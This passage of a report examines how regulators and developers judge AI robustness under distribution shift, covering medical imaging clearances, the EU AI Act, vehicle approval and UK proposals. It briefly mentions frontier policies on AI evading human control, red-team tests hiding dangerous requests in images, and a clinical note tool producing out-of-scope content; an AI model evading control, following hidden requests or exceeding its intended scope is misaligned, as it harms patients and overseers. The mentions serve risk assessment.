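A separate example, for a pharmacy chatbot, covers drug interactions, dosage limits and missing patient details, and requires the chatbot to refuse requests for prescription drugs. A tester can turn each item into a few measurable tests. But the examples don't include pass marks or estimates of how common or harmful each problem is, so a developer would have to add these before using the results to estimate risk.

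Among the biomedical models that Xian and colleagues surveyed, the most common evidence of robustness was similar performance on several datasets, which developers reported for a third of the models. This is weak evidence when nobody knows how the datasets differ. Developers reported tests on deliberately shifted data for only 5.9% of the models and on synthetic data for 3.9%.

### Stating the operational design domain

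A list of tests can be complete only for a stated range of use. For a driverless car, this range is called the operational design domain (ODD), and it might specify certain roads, speeds and weather. Khlaaf proposes extending the idea to AI in general, with categories for the application, the people involved, how harm could occur, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake.

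Stating an ODD is hardest for general-purpose models. A hospital can limit an X-ray model to adult chest films from four types of scanner, and software can check most of those limits. A general assistant may receive a photograph of a rash, a tax form or a frayed cable, with any question attached. Khlaaf argues that without an ODD, the number of possible applications makes the risk of such models "intractable" to evaluate. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than a "generic" vehicle.

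This works well when a company builds a narrow product on top of a general model, but less well when the product is itself a general assistant, because users choose the tasks. The developer could assess the most common and most dangerous uses separately, but would still have to estimate how often people do something else. An ODD such as "images similar to the training data" wouldn't solve this, because users can't tell whether an image meets that condition and detectors are unreliable at it.

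### The safety case and unknown conditions

A safety case brings these parts together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo describes its own as an explanation of the system, the methods and metrics used to validate it, and the results. Salako and Muhammad mention an approach called Assurance 2.0, which also makes defeaters explicit. These are facts that would undermine a claim if they turned out to be true. Part of a safety case for the hypothetical X-ray system might look like this:

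| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads only films within its ODD | Software checks the patient's age and the scanner type | Some records are wrong |
| It misses 5% of findings in familiar films and 25% in unfamiliar ones | Tests on labelled films of both kinds | The hospital changes how it confirms the diagnosis |
| No more than 40% of films are unfamiliar | Monthly estimates from the OOD detector | The detector misses a new kind of film |
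| Radiologists miss no more than 10% of findings in the films they receive | An audit with second readers | Extra work makes the radiologists less accurate |

The top-level claim is that the resulting harm stays below a limit. How much risk is acceptable is a separate decision. If a defeater (a possible reason the argument fails) turns out to be true, the assessor can change the part of the calculation it affects and check whether the top-level claim still holds.

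The sum should include a separate term for unknown conditions. Suppose staff check 300 random films that show the finding, and every one fits a condition that the developer tested. By the rule of three, up to 1% of such films could still fall outside the tested conditions. If the model missed the finding in all of them, that would add as many as 20 misses a year to the total for 2,000 films.

A hospital might accept 20 extra misses, but this approach is of little use for rare and deadly failures. For Waymo's fleet in late 2025, 1% would have meant about 20,000 miles a week in untested conditions. The check also relies on staff recognizing a film that doesn't fit, and a human reader could easily miss the hospital-specific signs that Zech and colleagues' network used. The limit applies only to the period the sample came from, so a new scanner or disease could make it obsolete.

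For this reason, a safety case has to change while the system is in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) suggests that detecting a shift can trigger retraining of the model and the detector, and revision of the safety case and the ODD. Waymo says it evaluates each new release before deployment and uses crash data afterwards to check whether the process works. The release that drove past school buses presumably passed that evaluation, so an approver should ask how Waymo has since changed its safety case as well as its software.

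## What approval bodies require

The product and the country determine who decides whether the evidence for a system is good enough, and sometimes that is the developer.

| Product | Who decides | Robustness evidence | Numerical limit | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI in the US | The FDA | Tests of the software, often also of doctors using it | No general one | Reports of harm, and rules on updates |
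| Medical AI in the EU | Usually a notified body, a certifier designated by a government | Technical and clinical evidence | No general one | Monitoring by the manufacturer |
| Car in the US | The manufacturer | No general test of driving software on unfamiliar scenes | None for this | Investigations and recalls |
| Driverless car in the EU | A national authority | Scenario tests, road tests and an audit | An indicative death rate | Reports to the authority |
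| General-purpose model | Mostly the developer | Mainly tests for dangerous capabilities | None for accuracy under shift | Incident reports under some laws |

None of these regimes has a general rule such as "accuracy may fall by at most five points at a new hospital". The developer usually proposes the tests and pass marks, and the approver judges whether they suit the intended use.

### How medical AI reaches the US market

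A developer generally needs the FDA's permission to sell software meant to find disease in medical images. A general assistant doesn't become a medical device just because some doctors show it X-rays, but a company that markets the same model for reading X-rays would need that permission.

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route. The developer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the developer can make a De Novo request. The FDA then creates a new category with its own requirements, and later devices can use the first one as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the developer must show, without relying on a predicate, that the device is safe and effective.

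*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, by the consultancy Innolitics, lists 86 AI devices authorized that quarter, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo. The median traditional 510(k) took 170.5 days, while the two De Novo requests took 328 and 485 days. Developers therefore have a good reason to look for a predicate, even a distant one.

A device can be cleared using a predicate that detects quite different findings. The FDA (2025) found ChestView US substantially equivalent to Aorta-CAD, which marks signs of a calcified or widened aorta. ChestView US marks suspected nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and abnormalities of the pleural space and the centre of the chest on X-rays. Its developer, Gleamer, argued that the different findings didn't amount to a new intended use because both products mark areas for a doctor to consider.

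The regulation for this category of products, 21 CFR 892.2070, requires tests of the software alone and of doctors using it. Evidence of robustness has to come from these tests, because equivalence to a product that looks for different findings doesn't provide it. The regulation also requires enough test cases to estimate performance for important patient groups and types of image acquisition, but it sets no minimum accuracy for any of these groups or types.

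### What the public files show about sites and subgroups

In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which is built on a foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to several tasks). DeepHealth describes it as one of the first cleared products of this kind for chest X-rays (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). The clearance covers a detection aid for four categories of finding and doesn't extend to other uses of the foundation model, such as writing reports.

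The same underlying model already analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year in Europe, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). These examinations could provide excellent evidence of how the model performs on unfamiliar scanners and patients, but only if someone checks a sample of its answers, because the number of examinations alone doesn't show how often the model is right.

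Chest XRay's four categories match those of ChestView US. AuntMinnie's *RadNet acquires Gleamer to expand DeepHealth's AI portfolio* reports that DeepHealth's parent company, RadNet, has bought Gleamer. Chest XRay may therefore be a successor to ChestView US, but the older product's results wouldn't establish how well the new one performs.

The FDA usually publishes a summary of the evidence, written by the developer, after a 510(k) clearance. The summaries for ChestView US and for qXR-Detect, a similar product from Qure.ai that the FDA cleared in January 2026, show what a hospital can learn from such a file:

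| | ChestView US | qXR-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for testing the software alone | 3,884 | Mostly from 40 US states |
| AUC, lowest to highest category | 0.922 to 0.973 | 0.879 to 0.958 |
| Cases for testing doctors | 240 | 301 |
| Test results by hospital | None | None |
| Test results by scanner, age or sex | None | None |

The qXR-Detect test set was about half male and half female, with ages from 22 to over 85. This makes the average result more relevant to US patients than one from a single hospital would be, but it doesn't show that the product works equally well for all of them.

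Qure.ai trained the product on about 2.5 million X-rays from the US, the EU, India, Vietnam and Brazil. The summary doesn't specify whether any hospital supplied both training and test images, so a reader can't tell how much of the test was external validation.

These gaps are in the public summaries. The FDA may have received more detailed results, since the regulation requires enough cases to analyse subgroups. The regulation also requires the product's labelling to summarize such analyses, so a hospital should ask the developer for the labelling before assuming that nobody did the analyses.

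Both developers also tested doctors with and without the software. With qXR-Detect, the average detection rate of 18 readers rose from 89.0% to 93.4%, and the share of unaffected cases they correctly cleared rose from 55.6% to 62.2%. These studies come closer to measuring what matters to patients than tests of the software alone, because a doctor can catch the software's mistakes or be misled by them. But the studies used stored images, and the readers knew they were in a study.

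The benefit can also depend on who uses the product. ChestView US raised emergency doctors' AUC for finding nodules by 0.136, but radiologists' by only 0.038. A hospital that bought it for its radiologists based on the emergency doctors' results would get less benefit than it expected, even if its patients and scanners matched those in the test.

ChestView US has a basic form of abstention. If an examination falls outside its approved use or lacks necessary information, the software returns the label "OUT OF SCOPE" and an explanation. This could stop it from reading a child's X-ray, since the product is for adults only. The summary does not describe a check for adult chest X-rays that are within scope but unlike the training data.

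At its more sensitive threshold setting, ChestView US detected 82.9% of nodule cases and correctly cleared 95.6% of cases without nodules. At its stricter setting, it detected 48.2% and correctly cleared 99.4%. Its summary also does not indicate whether either setting performs consistently across hospitals. Basar and colleagues found large differences between hospitals for another product at its default setting.

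### Breakthrough designation is not authorization

The FDA has given "breakthrough" designation to some products that draft whole radiology reports. The designation is for devices that could diagnose or treat life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. The developer gets more contact with FDA staff and priority when it applies to sell the device, but it still has to obtain clearance or approval through one of the ordinary routes.

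Aidoc received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation in June 2026 for First Read, which drafts text from chest X-rays. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that First Read would cover more than 100 findings. A radiologist would keep final approval of each report, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

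Aidoc's wider platform has analysed more than 120 million patient cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Most of those cases presumably involved other tasks, such as flagging urgent scans, so they would be weak evidence that First Read describes an unusual chest X-ray correctly.

Harrison.ai received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in November 2026 for a product that combines the current image with earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes the product as investigational and says the FDA has neither cleared nor approved it. It also says that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization. This figure understates the share that will eventually succeed, because developers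 of recently designated devices have had little time to apply.

Harrison.ai also reports that drafts cut radiologists' reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In an internal test, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. If radiologists missed 100 of 1,000 abnormalities, the drafts would contain about 63 of those 100. The 63% figure doesn't measure how many of the other 900 the drafts omit, or how often a radiologist using the drafts would then miss them too.

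A product that takes text as well as images needs tests that an image-only detector doesn't. When Restrepo and colleagues gave GPT-5 an X-ray with text from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. Before clearing a product like Harrison.ai's, the FDA could ask for the same test with histories and old reports from the wrong patient, and measure whether radiologists notice the mistake in the draft.

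### Updating a device after clearance

A developer normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. However, the developer can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its original application, describing future changes, how it will test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

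The August 2025 version of FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plans are still a minority practice. Twelve of the records that Innolitics counted for the second quarter of 2026 mention one.

Qure.ai's plan for qXR-Detect allows two changes. The company can retrain the model on new X-rays from different parts of the US, and it can replace the part of the network that processes images, currently a convolutional neural network, with a newer design called a vision transformer. In both cases, Qure.ai must compare the new version with the original and show improvement without a decline in any of the six categories of finding. It then locks the new version, so the model doesn't keep learning from hospitals' images.

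Retraining on data from more places could well make the product more robust. But the plan triggers retraining when a suitable dataset arrives, not when measured accuracy falls at a hospital, so a hospital with a new scanner might wait a long time for a version that handles it well.

The test of the new version may also miss a drop in performance at a single hospital. Qure.ai plans to test retrained versions for non-inferiority, meaning that the new version isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and one hospital supplies 5% of the test cases. If detection falls by 20 points there and stays the same elsewhere, the average falls by one point, so the new version could still pass.

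D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed could by itself alter a model's performance on an unfamiliar camera, and replacing the image encoder is a much larger change. Qure.ai's plan includes subgroup analysis for this change. That analysis would be most useful if it covered scanners and hospitals, including some that supplied no training data, as well as patients' age and sex.

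Once Qure.ai approves an update, it releases the new version to users worldwide, so faults reach every hospital as quickly as improvements do. Similarly, a Waymo release that made cars drive past school buses reached most of the fleet. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping a few hundred of its own labelled images and testing each new version on them before using it.

Manufacturers must also report serious injuries and deaths that their devices may have caused or contributed to. These reports are a poor way to detect a gradual loss of accuracy. If a model starts missing more small nodules, doctors may not find the missed nodules for months and may never connect them with the software.

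### Where FDA guidance is still unfinished

The agency's broader advice on AI devices has less force than its advice on change plans, because it was still a draft marked "not for implementation" in July 2026. The FDA had put finalizing it on the lower-priority list in its 2026 fiscal year agenda. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends what developers should include in an application and how they should manage risk over a device's life. Its recommendations include reporting performance in relevant subgroups and providing evidence that the test data represent the intended patients.

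Because the FDA's guidance is a draft, developers will find it harder to predict exactly what a reviewer will request. The reviewer can still ask for the evidence the draft describes under the law and the regulation for the device's category, and even final guidance is normally non-binding.

Regulation of generative devices, such as products that draft reports or answer questions, is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate these devices and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

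The paper outlines a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors are trained and examined. In the first stage, benchmarks would test the device's clinical knowledge, analysis, safety and communication. They would also test its "generalizability across relevant inputs and populations" (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), which is the part closest to out-of-distribution testing. The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check the device under real or representative conditions.

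Clinical confirmation wouldn't always require a study that follows new patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes options that include running the device without letting it affect care and having clinicians judge its answers. The FDA is also considering whether independent organizations could maintain test datasets or do parts of the assessment. Independently maintained datasets could help keep test images out of training data, especially if developers never saw the images.

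Medical exams are a useful model for deciding which skills to test, but a pass means less for an AI system than for a doctor. An examiner can assume that a doctor who answers a question about a scan has looked at it, but GPT-5 scored 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions in Gu and colleagues' test without receiving the images. A competency assessment for AI would therefore need stress tests that medical exams don't include.

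One proposal, described in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, would assess the final device as users receive it, rather than the foundation model underneath. This makes sense because the prompt, the image processing and the alarm threshold can all change the results. It would also mean a developer who switches to a newer foundation model can't simply rely on the old device's scores.

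### The EU's AI Act and medical device law

In the EU, a medical AI product must comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body must usually review software that provides information for diagnosis before it can carry the CE mark. The regulation requires "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with the intended use. It also requires clinical evidence and continued monitoring, but it sets no limit on how much accuracy may drop from one hospital to another.

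The AI Act generally treats AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside review. Most diagnostic imaging software meets this test. The notified body would check compliance with the AI Act during its medical device review, so the developer wouldn't need a separate AI approval.

Several articles of the Act bear on distribution shift:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process that covers foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The developer must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance.
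- Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the places and settings where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.
- Article 13 requires instructions that state the tested accuracy and robustness, along with known circumstances that could reduce them.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings.

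The developer of a pneumonia detector could meet Article 9 by deciding before testing that the detection rate must stay above 85% at each of five outside hospitals. The developer would then report any hospital where the rate fell short and explain how it had addressed the problem. But the Act doesn't prescribe the 85% threshold, the number of hospitals or even the use of detection rate. A developer could instead propose an average over all sites, and the notified body would have to recognize that this might hide a failure at one of them.

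Article 10 is probably the most useful of these for an approver. It lets a notified body ask why a product for bedside X-rays was trained mostly on X-rays of patients who could stand. Article 13 would help the hospital, because a developer that knows its product does worse on bedside X-rays would have to say so in the instructions.

These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The original Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products, and the "digital omnibus" amendments move it to 2 August 2028. Until then, a notified body reviewing an X-ray product has to rely mainly on medical device law. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring, the amendments move the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

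Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonized standards that turn the Act's general requirements into more specific methods, but they missed their original 2025 deadline. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to have met the requirements it covers. Without these standards, two notified bodies could reasonably demand quite different evidence of robustness for the same detector.

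The link between the two laws may also change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act that covers products such as cars. The high-risk duties don't apply directly to products in that part, so lawmakers would have to add any equivalent requirements to medical device law.

### Vehicle approval before and after sale

The US and the EU differ most clearly in how they regulate cars. In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve models before sale. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but they include no general test of whether driving software can handle an unfamiliar scene.

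NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are on the road, as it did in the school-bus, flood and glare investigations described earlier. It can investigate a suspected defect, demand data and order a recall, and it requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires a permit for driverless cars, and the company must identify the operational design domain in which they will drive.

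In the EU, a national authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. An approved technical organization carries out or witnesses the tests, and an ordinary approval in one member state is valid in the others. The AI Act's robustness duties don't apply directly to cars, because the EU handles their safety through vehicle law.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 is the main EU law for fully driverless vehicles. The manufacturer must describe where the vehicle can drive and show how it handles normal traffic, hazards and faults. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests its claims on tracks and roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report serious incidents.

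This regulation gives an unusually concrete figure, an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation that a manufacturer could use for comparable transport services. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night. The manufacturer therefore has to combine road tests with simulation and a safety argument. The limit covers all driving together, with no separate limits for fog, floods or unusual roadworks.

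UN rules provide much of the technical basis for vehicle approval in Europe and in other countries that apply them, such as Japan. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways, and Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. In January 2026, an expert group agreed the newest UN text, which covers automated driving systems more broadly. It combines an audit of the manufacturer, a safety case, physical tests and monitoring in use, and aims for systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

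The standard of a "competent and careful" driver suits systems that learn to drive from data, because no list of track tests could include every scene. But an authority still has to make that standard measurable by deciding which scenes to compare, how well people handle them and how many trials are enough.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a test case for the European approval system, relies on cameras and a neural network trained to turn images into driving decisions. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 as a driver-assistance system rather than a driverless car, because a person must supervise it.

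Existing UN rules didn't cover everything the software does, so the approval also relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if tests show at least an equivalent level of safety. The approval is provisional and at first valid only in the country that grants it, although other member states can accept it before the EU makes a common decision.

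NHTSA's investigation of the crashes in glare and dust identifies a specific condition to check, though it doesn't show that RDW was wrong, since the American software, roads and rules may differ. Another member state could ask for test results in low sun, with a dirty camera and with the driver briefly looking away, because supervision only helps if the driver notices the problem in time.

### What release reviews cover for general-purpose models

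A general-purpose VLM can reach the public without the kind of approval given to a car or a medical device. The developer usually reviews the model itself and decides whether to release it. Company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concentrate on severe risks, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that evade human control or speed up AI research.

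The thresholds in the policies mostly describe capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as skill at finding software flaws. None of them concerns how much accuracy a model loses on dim photographs or on scans from a hospital not represented in its training data. Developers often publish image benchmark scores and rates of false statements when they release a model, but poor results don't usually block the release.

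The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists four risks for every such developer to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

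California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Its definition of these risks involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A VLM that misreads one X-ray in ten at one hospital could harm many patients over several years without any single incident coming close to those thresholds.

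Some of this testing uses unfamiliar inputs. For example, a tester might hide a dangerous request in an image to see whether the model still refuses it. But these inputs are usually deliberate attacks, and a hospital can learn very little from the results about whether the model can read films from an old portable X-ray machine.

A developer's release review can't replace approval for a specific use. If a company turns a general model into a product for reading X-rays, medical device law applies to that product. If a warehouse operator uses the same model to detect people near forklifts, the operator may have to arrange the relevant robustness tests itself.

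## How the evidence should count in approval decisions

Current rules mostly leave developers and approvers to decide how much accuracy a model may lose at a new site. People who want clearer rules disagree about how much evidence should be required before deployment, who should collect the rest afterward, and what standard a system has to beat.

The fullest recent proposal comes from the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up in September 2025 by the country's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. The government accepted all 44 on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but this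 doesn't by itself change the law.

The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a "sandbox" in which developers and regulators try out rules on real products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products studied between April 2025 and March 2026. Four took part only in simulations, and the developers produced the case studies themselves. The results are therefore more useful for finding problems with a rule than for measuring how common those problems are.

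### Strong evidence before use

One position is that a developer should prove a system safe before patients depend on it, with more proof for more dangerous uses. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *MHRA's Tallon says agency wants risk-proportionate device, AI regulation* that the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, favours rules in proportion to risk. The best argument for requiring proof beforehand is that a failing system can harm many patients before anyone notices.

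HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 61% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence considered the current requirements for clinical evidence insufficient. The call drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People chose whether to respond, so the percentage doesn't measure opinion across the UK.

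The main objection is that pre-deployment tests can miss what happens in use. TORTUS, an Airlock product that turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes, had two safety mechanisms that both worked in offline tests. The mechanism that removes invented content worked equally well in real conditions. The one that blocks attempts to manipulate the system into going beyond its purpose made no significant difference there, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it.

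Supporters of early proof can reply that this is a reason to make the tests more realistic, which the MHRA also recommends. That reply is weaker for rare harms. Kalra and Paddock showed that no developer of driverless cars could drive enough miles before release to demonstrate a low death rate.

### Provisional approval with monitoring

The Commission proposes approving new models in stages. Its announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares the first stage to the L-plates that learner drivers display in the UK. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the developer would get fuller authorisation only after the model had performed well in practice. According to HTN, this stage could take place at healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls.

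The announcement gives no minimum accuracy or minimum number of patients for entering or leaving the first stage, so the proposal could turn out strict or lenient depending on the rules the MHRA writes.

Monitoring would continue as long as a product is in use. Manufacturers would have a process for reporting falls in performance, the public could search for safety problems with a particular device, and the MHRA could fine companies that break the law. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, argues that generative AI can change after deployment, so a single approval can't settle whether it is safe.

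Neither the announcement nor HTN's account specifies who would pay for monitoring. The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's duties, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Hugh Harvey argues that the shift from approval to monitoring will benefit patients only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring (Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*). Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, says "the real test" is the capacity of the National Health Service (NHS) to monitor AI.

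Who pays for monitoring could affect the results. A manufacturer that pays has little reason to search hard for missed diagnoses. If hospitals pay, the poorest may monitor the least, and their older equipment may differ the most from the equipment used to collect the training data.

At a conference in Boston in October 2026, officials from the US FDA and the UK MHRA also discussed regulatory frameworks that would better suit generative AI products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. "Streamlined" could mean requiring fewer repeated applications, which would save time without weakening the tests, or requiring less evidence, which would leave approvers knowing even less about how a model handles unfamiliar inputs.

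### Narrow approval that widens

An approver can also first approve use only under the conditions that the evidence covers, then add others as evidence arrives. Khlaaf's proposal to assess each intended use separately is consistent with this approach. Two Airlock developers explored versions of it. Eye2Gene, which helps identify genetic eye diseases, might add genes one at a time under a protocol fixed in advance. The developer of Octopath, which reviews tissue slides for cancer, asked whether a model that works on several cancers could extend to new ones without full revalidation.

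This approach reduces the harm from unfamiliar inputs only if the product stays within its limits. The MHRA reports that TORTUS produced possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and in 20% with them. Neither a statement of intended use nor a disclaimer would have prevented this. Approvers would need to test whether the product stays within its limits, just as they test accuracy.

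Narrow approval can also delay some patients' access to a product. If the product already sells well to large hospitals, its developer may never collect the data needed to extend the approval to small ones.

### Local validation

Another option is for each hospital to test a system on its own patients before using it. This deals directly with differences between hospitals in scanners, patients and working habits. The MHRA warns that even a national test dataset may not replace local validation, because AI that reads tissue slides can be sensitive to how a laboratory stains and scans them.

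The Commission would support this work with a toolbox that helps healthcare providers judge whether they are ready for a product, and with a shared collection of good practices. But even with the toolbox, a small hospital may have too few patients with a disease to measure a model's accuracy. Small hospitals could pool their cases if their patients and equipment are similar.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that the law shouldn't treat these models as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarizes the proposal and includes interviews with three experts who support it.

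There is a good case for applying a lighter rule to models that a centre trains and uses on its own patients. These models face a smaller shift when the patients are similar, and the centre's staff can check both the training data and the results. The case is weaker if the centre shares the model with an affiliated clinic. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model did worse at a second hospital, so the lighter rule should stop applying when another site uses the model. Even at the original centre, a new scanner or a new group of patients would require another test.

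### Comparison with present practice

The last position is that a system should have to beat current care instead of meeting an absolute standard. If doctors miss 10% of findings, refusing a system that misses 6% also harms patients. Some of the Airlock's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription.

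The comparison has to account for how serious the errors are. A system that makes half as many mistakes as doctors could still do more harm if its mistakes involve drug doses and theirs involve spelling. Airlock participants therefore proposed combining the frequency of errors with their severity. A model can also repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes.

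Human performance can also be a poor reference. The MHRA says Octopath detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported a high proportion of these detections. A test that treated the pathologists' counts as correct would mark the system down for finding dividing cells they had missed.

### One system under five rules

The rules can lead to different decisions about the same system. Suppose a country has 10,000 chest X-rays a year that show a certain finding, 9,000 at large hospitals and 1,000 spread evenly across 20 small ones. Clinicians miss 10% of the findings at both kinds of hospital. An AI system that would replace their reading misses 6% at large hospitals and 18% at small ones, and it raises false alarms at the same rate as the clinicians.

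| Where hospitals use the system | Missed at large hospitals | Missed at small hospitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everywhere | 540 | 180 | 720 |
| Large hospitals only | 540 | 100 | 640 |

Using the system everywhere would prevent 280 misses overall but cause 80 more at small hospitals. Each rule leads to a decision that depends on a fact missing from these figures:

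| Rule | Likely decision | Missing fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence before use | Wait for a study that follows patients at both kinds of hospital | How often a missed finding leads to serious harm |
| Provisional approval with monitoring | Start at a few hospitals of each kind, with a rule for stopping | Whether the hospitals would discover the extra misses |
| Narrow approval | Approve for large hospitals only | Why the system does worse at small hospitals |
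| Local validation | Large hospitals accept it, and small ones can't be sure | How many confirmed cases each hospital has |
| Comparison with present practice | Approve everywhere on the average, or only at large hospitals if compared site by site | How many findings clinicians at small hospitals really miss |

Narrow approval gives the best result here, but it could restrict the wrong thing. If the system does worse at small hospitals because they take more bedside X-rays, it will also do worse on bedside X-rays at large hospitals. The approver should then restrict the type of X-ray instead of the type of hospital.

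The comparison with clinicians could also reverse the decision. Suppose small hospitals have no radiologist at night, and their clinicians miss 25% of findings. Using the system only at large hospitals would then lead to 790 missed findings a year, compared with 720 if every hospital used it. An approver who assumed that clinicians perform equally well everywhere would deny small hospitals a system that misses fewer findings than their clinicians do.

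The problem would be hard to detect by monitoring any one small hospital. Each has 50 X-rays a year with the finding, so there would be nine misses on average with the system and five without it. Even if the true miss rate were 10% everywhere, about one of the 20 small hospitals would record nine or more misses in a year by chance. Pooling the results would make the difference clear, with 180 misses instead of 100, but only if someone used follow-up scans to confirm the diagnoses of patients the system had cleared. A provisional approval should therefore specify who will pool the results and who will pay for the scans.

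### Whether one weak group should block approval

Some people would refuse approval to any system whose worst-group accuracy falls below a fixed threshold. In the foreword to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the Commission's leaders sympathize with the concern behind this rule, describing a public that wants to know AI's effect "not only on some people, or on the majority, but on everyone". In workshops with 78 members of the public, the Health Foundation developed the principle that AI shouldn't lead to worse care for any group.

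A system that fails a fixed threshold can still pass if each group's results are compared with its present care. Suppose clinicians miss 20% of skin cancers on dark skin and 8% on light skin, while a system misses 12% and 6%. The system would improve care for both groups, but a rule that no group's miss rate may exceed 10% would block it.

Comparing a system with present care can allow inequality to grow. If the system missed 18% of cases on dark skin and 2% on light skin, both groups would still benefit, but the gap would widen from 12 points to 16. The Commission wants AI to reduce such gaps. More testing can't settle whether to accept a small gain for one group and a large gain for another, so the approver has to make that value judgement openly.

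Small samples make it hard to apply a miss-rate threshold to any group. If a system misses 9 of 50 findings in a group, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate is about 9.8% to 31%. A rule that blocks only systems proven to miss more than 10% would approve it. If another system misses 12 of 200, its interval is 3.5% to 10.2%, so a rule that requires proof of a rate below 10% would block it. The burden of proof can therefore matter more than the threshold, and approval should require stronger evidence where a miss does more harm.

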